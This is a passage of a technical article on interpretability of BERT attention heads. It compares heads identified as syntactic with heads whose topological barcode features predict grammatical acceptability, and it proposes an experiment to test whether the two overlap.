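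The list also depends on the method. In *Improving Syntactic Probing Correctness and Robustness with Control Tasks*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2023) ranked the heads of BERT-base in four ways for each of several relations. One method measured where a head's attention goes, as Clark and colleagues did. Another masked one word of a related pair and identified the word whose attention changed most. The other two were variants that also accounted for the size of the token vectors. The rank correlations between the four methods were always below 0.38, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship.

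Ma and colleagues found that many highly ranked heads simply linked words that often occur together. They lowered the rank of heads that still linked two words after the sentence was made ungrammatical, or that linked randomly chosen pairs. This raised the correlations by at least 0.10. The top heads were mostly in the middle layers with or without the correction, so researchers can agree that syntactic heads are mostly in those layers and still identify different heads as syntactic.

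### Do the papers count from 0 or from 1?

Cherniavskii and colleagues number their heads from 0, but it isn't clear whether Clark and colleagues do. Clark's table has neither a head 0 nor a head 12, so its heads could be numbered from 0 or from 1. Clark's code repository, *attention analysis*, stores the weights in arrays that Python indexes from 0, but its instructions don't explain how those indices match the head labels in the paper.

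A head with an obvious pattern provides a better clue. Vig (2019) showed in *Deconstructing BERT* that head 0 in layer 2 of the uncased BERT-base puts nearly all its attention on the next word. Vig's software counts layers and heads from 0, so this is the same head as 3-1, Clark and colleagues' example of the pattern, if they count from 1. The two could be different heads, because Clark and colleagues found five that put more than half of their attention on the next token, including two in layer 2. But it would be a coincidence if the layer and head numbers of two different heads both differed by exactly one, so Clark and colleagues probably count from 1.

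The comparison also requires both studies to have used the same checkpoint (set of trained weights). The example commands in Clark's repository use the uncased model, and the match with Vig's head also suggests that model. However, Clark's paper describes attention to special tokens as similar "for the uncased BERT model", an odd qualification if all its results came from that model. Cherniavskii and colleagues used BERT-base without fine-tuning, but that name covers both cased and uncased versions. If the two studies used different versions, any shared head numbers are coincidental.

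### Comparing the two lists

If both studies did use the same checkpoint, we can convert Cherniavskii and colleagues' labels to Clark and colleagues' numbering. Nine different heads were best on at least one of the 12 grammatical phenomena in BLiMP when the H0 mean chose between two sentences. Their layers probably start at 0, but could start at 1:

| Cherniavskii and colleagues' layers start at | Their heads in Clark and colleagues' numbering | Heads in both lists | Expected from the layers alone |
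|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4-8, 7-2, 8-1, 8-12, 9-1, 9-9, 9-10, 10-8, 12-8 | 8-1 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 3-8, 6-2, 7-1, 7-12, 8-1, 8-9, 8-10, 9-8, 11-8 | 8-1 and 8-10 | 1.5 |

If Clark and colleagues count from 0 after all, the lists have no heads in common.

One or two matches are no evidence that the two methods pick out the same heads, because both lists favour the middle layers, which makes chance matches more likely. Two lists of nine heads drawn at random from all 144 would share 9 × 9/144 = 0.56 heads on average. In the second row, however, Cherniavskii and colleagues have three heads in layer 8 and Clark and colleagues have four, so random choices among that layer's 12 heads would produce 3 × 4/12 = 1 match on average. Adding up the same calculation for every layer gives 1.5 expected matches, and two or more would occur nearly half the time.

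The heads' functions don't correspond closely either. The determiner head, 8-11, isn't the best topological head for determiner–noun agreement under either numbering. The direct-object head, 8-10, appears only in the second row. It is best there for words like "ever" and "any", not for argument structure, which includes whether a verb takes an object. Head 8-1, which links clausal complements to their verbs, fits slightly better. In the second row, it is the best head overall and for control and raising, which involve a verb's complement. However, both lists give only the best heads, so the determiner head could still be a close second for determiner–noun agreement.

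The two sets of heads match much more clearly by layer. Eight of Clark and colleagues' nine heads are in layers 6 to 9, and seven of the nine topological heads are in layers 7 to 10 or 6 to 9, depending on how the layers are numbered. But syntax may not be the reason, because [SEP] also gets most of BERT's attention in roughly these layers, and this strongly affects the H0 bars whether or not a head tracks grammar.

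### Ranking heads by their influence on a classifier

Perez and Reinauer ranked the heads of uncased BERT-base after fine-tuning it on CoLA, for four epochs in the main experiment. They turned each head's H0 barcode into a small image, roughly a blurred histogram of the death values, and made a second image for loops. With 144 heads, this gave 288 images per sentence, and they trained a neural network to predict acceptability from them.

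1. For one sentence, they calculated how much the network's output would respond to a small change in each pixel (the gradient).
2. They averaged the sizes of these responses over each image, and then over the head's two images.
3. They averaged the head's scores over many sentences.

The highest-scoring heads hardly changed with the number of sentences or the symmetrisation. Most were in the later layers, which, as Perez and Reinauer point out, fine-tuning changes most. Clark and colleagues' nine syntactic heads are all in layer 9 or earlier.

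To test the ranking, they trained new classifiers on only the top heads' images, and then on the images from all the other heads. With all 144 heads, the MCC was 0.539, compared with 0.518 for the fine-tuned BERT itself:

| Number of top heads | MCC with only these heads | MCC without these heads |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.492 | 0.537 |
| 2 | 0.560 | 0.540 |
| 3 | 0.554 | 0.537 |
| 5 | 0.553 | 0.514 |
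| 10 | 0.545 | 0.533 |
| 30 | 0.582 | 0.517 |
| 50 | 0.557 | 0.486 |
| 70 | 0.557 | 0 |

Ten heads did as well as all 144, and so did two. The small gains over the full set may not be real, since the test set has only 1,043 sentences. In other versions of the experiment, ten heads again did about as well as 144, but smaller sets sometimes did worse. With minimum symmetrisation, for instance, the MCC fell from 0.548 with all the heads to 0.497 with two.

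Removing the ten best heads also makes almost no difference, so those heads are sufficient for the classifier but not necessary. Other heads' barcodes must contain much of the same information. With the mean, however, removing ten heads lowered the MCC from 0.546 to 0.484. The zero in the last row means that the classifier labelled every sentence unacceptable. This looks like a training failure, because removing the same 70 heads left an MCC of 0.540 with minimum symmetrisation and 0.562 after ten epochs of fine-tuning.

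This redundancy makes short lists hard to compare. If several heads have similar barcodes, a small change in the method could put a different one at the top. Clark and colleagues found that heads in the same layer often attend in similar ways. Two methods might therefore choose different heads from the same layer that do nearly the same thing, and the count of shared heads would be zero.

Syntax is also spread over several heads. When Clark and colleagues trained a simple parser on a weighted sum of all the heads' attention, it attached 61% of words correctly, compared with 34.5% for the best single head. Letting the weights depend on the words, so that the determiner head could count more for "the", raised this to 77%. The same parser reached only 30% on a BERT with trained word and position vectors but random weights elsewhere.

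Perez and Reinauer's top heads depend on the task. On short extracts from film reviews, the five best heads for CoLA gave 72.4% accuracy, while the five best for the reviews gave 89.5%. The two classifiers also had different designs, but both scored 89.8% with all 144 heads. The CoLA heads' barcodes are therefore particularly useful for judging acceptability, although this doesn't show that the heads track dependencies.

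### How a star can carry a syntactic signal

Perez and Reinauer examined the attention of the three best heads on ten acceptable and ten unacceptable sentences. In nearly every case, most of the attention went to [SEP], so the H0 bars mainly record when each token joins [SEP].

Perez and Reinauer argue that attention to [SEP] contains useful information and isn't "only a way for the head to do no operation". This seems to conflict with Clark and colleagues' view of it as a default, or no-op, but they can both be right. Clark and colleagues' gradient measurements concern how much attention to [SEP] affects BERT's own predictions, while Perez and Reinauer's results show what a separate classifier can learn from that attention. A default can be informative because it shows whether the head's function applied.

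Suppose a head links direct objects to their verbs, as head 8-10 does. In "She saw the red bird", suppose "bird" puts 0.40 of its attention on "saw" and 0.55 on [SEP], while the other four words each put 0.90 on [SEP]. If we leave out [CLS] and symmetrise each pair of weights by taking the larger one, the spanning tree is a star centred on [SEP]. Four bars have length 0.10 and the bar for "bird" has length 0.45, so the H0 mean is 0.17.

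In the unacceptable sentence "She slept the red bird", "slept" doesn't take an object, so suppose the head doesn't link "bird" to a verb and all five words put 0.90 on [SEP]. The tree is still a star, but every bar has length 0.10, so the H0 mean is 0.10. The barcodes of the two sentences differ because of the syntactic link between "saw" and "bird" in the first, even though neither tree contains a dependency edge. If we remove [SEP] from the first graph, saw–bird becomes the strongest edge of the words-only tree. A head can therefore be both syntactic and topologically informative even if its full tree has a UUAS of zero.

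In this example the acceptable sentence has the higher H0 mean, but Cherniavskii and colleagues' rule for single heads was to choose the sentence with the lower mean. A comparison of heads should therefore count either direction as informative if it is consistent.

Perez and Reinauer also examined which bars influenced the classifier. For acceptable sentences, most bars pushed the prediction towards "acceptable", but bars that ended at distances of about 0.7 to 0.8 pushed it the other way. A single token with such a bar has no link stronger than about 0.3 to any other token. Its attention is spread thinly or goes mostly to itself, and no other token attends to it strongly. This might happen when a word has no clear place in the sentence, but it doesn't show that the head tracks a particular grammatical relation.

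Fine-tuning is another possible explanation. Earlier layers may detect that something is wrong with the sentence, and the token vectors could carry this information to later layers, where it changes how much attention goes to [SEP]. A late head could then have a very informative barcode without having any syntactic function.

Perez and Reinauer also tested whether the barcodes reflect the visible patterns of attention. They classified heads by hand according to whether the attention matrix showed a diagonal, a vertical stripe, both or neither. For each sentence, they measured how different the heads' barcodes were and mapped the heads so that those with similar barcodes were close together. On the H0 maps, the four types were mixed. A chain and a star can have identical H0 bars, so there was no strong reason to expect the types to separate.

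The maps showed that heads behave consistently across sentences. The maps for three example sentences each had a small cluster, with 23, 30 and 59 heads respectively. Twenty of the 23 heads in the first cluster were also in the second, and all 23 were in the third. Perez and Reinauer take this as evidence that heads specialise, but they found no common feature among the barcodes in the cluster, and consistent bars alone can't show what a head does.

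### Head roles in English and Russian

Proskurina, Piontkovskaya and Artemova (2023), in *Can BERT eat RuCoLA?*, carried out a similar analysis. They fine-tuned the cased English BERT-base on CoLA and a Russian BERT on RuCoLA, the Russian counterpart of CoLA. They used the same kinds of attention features as Cherniavskii and colleagues and added two: the largest number of edges that can be chosen without any two sharing a token, and whether every loop of more than three edges has a shortcut across it.

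They trained a linear classifier on these features and considered a head important if many of its features had large weights. In English, the important heads were mostly in the last two layers, while in Russian they were in the middle and later layers. For syntactic and morphological errors, however, middle-layer heads contributed more in both languages.

Proskurina and colleagues separated the heads that contributed most to correct predictions from those that contributed most to errors. The two groups overlapped only in the last layer, at head 0 in the English model and head 10 in the Russian one. A ranking of important heads that uses only the size of a classifier's weights can therefore mix helpful heads with harmful ones.

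With the graph features, the classifier caught 73.0% of syntactic errors in English, compared with 55.6% for the fine-tuned BERT, and 76.6% in Russian, compared with 55.7%. But the share of acceptable sentences that it accepted fell from 94.3% to 84.5% in English and from 92.1% to 80.6% in Russian, so some of the improvement in error detection may come from rejecting more sentences overall.

They also observed that in acceptable sentences, the strongest attention tended to go to a single token, usually the main verb, which is the root of the parse. In unacceptable sentences, the attention weights were more similar, and the graph had more components at the highest cut-off, which corresponds to more long bars. This pattern fits the rule that a lower H0 mean indicates acceptability, but it doesn't show that the spanning tree matches the parse. If every other word in "She saw the red bird" linked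 to "saw", the tree would contain only two of the parse's four edges.

The location of the important heads seems to depend on where fine-tuning changes the model. In the English model, fine-tuning changed the graph features mainly in the last four layers, while in the Russian model the changes grew steadily from the first layer to the last. Htut and colleagues found that fine-tuning BERT-large on CoLA hardly affected the accuracy of its syntactic heads. If the same is true of BERT-base, fine-tuning adds informative heads near the end of the network without moving the syntactic ones. The agreement between layers would then be strongest in a model without fine-tuning, or for syntactic and morphological errors alone.

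### A direct test

The lists can't settle whether the two kinds of head are the same, but a fairly simple experiment could.

1. Choose one checkpoint of BERT-base, without fine-tuning, so that every measurement refers to the same 144 heads.
2. On sentences with gold parses, remove [CLS] and [SEP], build each head's spanning tree and compute its UUAS.
3. On different sentences, such as the BLiMP pairs, record how often each head's H0 mean picks out the acceptable sentence. Score the head by how far this is from 50% in either direction.
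4. Rank the heads by both scores and correlate the ranks.

Using different sentences for the two scores prevents quirks of one set of texts from affecting both. Step 2 would also be worth repeating with the accuracy on each relation and the recall of longer edges.

If $d_i$ is the difference between head *i*'s two ranks, and there are no ties, the rank correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum_i d_i^2}{144\,(144^2 - 1)}$$

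If the heads were independent, chance would produce a correlation beyond ±0.16 about 5% of the time. Heads in the same layer tend to be alike, so the true margin is wider. In Ma and colleagues' results without controls, different ways of ranking syntactic heads correlate with one another at less than 0.38, so a modest correlation could still be meaningful.

Comparing the ten best heads in each ranking is easier to explain but less informative. Two random lists of ten from the 144 heads would share 10 × 10/144 = 0.69 heads on average, and three or more only about 2% of the time. If both lists came from the same four layers, the average would be 10 × 10/48 = 2.1, and the chance of sharing three or more would be about one in three. Shuffling the heads within each layer many times and counting the matches after each shuffle gives a better baseline.

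Attention to [SEP] and attention to the next token could both create a misleading correlation. A head that attends to the next token gets a fairly high UUAS from word order alone, and its strong links also give it short bars. One way to correct for this is a partial correlation, which estimates how closely two measures *x* and *y* are related once a third, *z*, has been taken into account:

$$r_{xy \cdot z} = \frac{r_{xy} - r_{xz}\, r_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{xz}^2)(1 - r_{yz}^2)}}$$

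Suppose UUAS and the H0 score correlate at 0.40, and each correlates at 0.60 with next-token attention. The partial correlation controlling for next-token attention is then (0.40 − 0.36)/0.64, or about 0.06, so nearly all of the apparent relationship is due to word order.

Controlling for the share of attention that goes to [SEP] could remove a real connection between a head's syntactic function and its barcode. If a syntactic head attends to [SEP] by default, that share is part of how its function affects the barcode. The experiment should therefore report the correlation with and without this control. Computing the H0 score again on the words alone would also show how much of the score depends on [SEP].

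Even a strong correlation wouldn't show that BERT uses these heads to judge grammar. Perez and Reinauer's removal experiment can't show this either, because it removed the heads' images from the classifier and left BERT unchanged. To test whether BERT uses the heads, one could set the outputs of informative heads, syntactic heads or both to zero inside BERT, then check how often it still gives the acceptable sentence of each pair a higher probability. The results should be compared with those from zeroing random heads in the same layers.

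If removing the informative heads does no more damage than removing random ones, their barcodes probably reflect information that BERT doesn't depend on those heads for. Since other heads may provide the same information, the experiment should remove groups of heads as well as single ones. Finding that the syntactic heads matter and the informative ones don't would be stronger evidence that the two kinds differ than any comparison of lists.

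*Revealing Redundant Syntax in Large Language Models through Multi-Hop Dependency Paths* (Sashida, Kojima and colleagues, 2026) has already done the syntactic half of this test for larger models. It scored how well heads in GPT-2 XL, Llama 3 8B, Qwen3-8B and BERT-large match dependency relations. It also scored matches to paths of two or three edges, so a direct link between "sat" and "in" can count as a match when the UD path between them goes through "tree".

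*Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) uses Clark and colleagues' method to measure syntactic attention in BERT-type models. Neither study needs H0 features for its purpose, but adding an H0 score for the same heads would complete the comparison. In the left-to-right models, the score would also have to account for attention to the first token.
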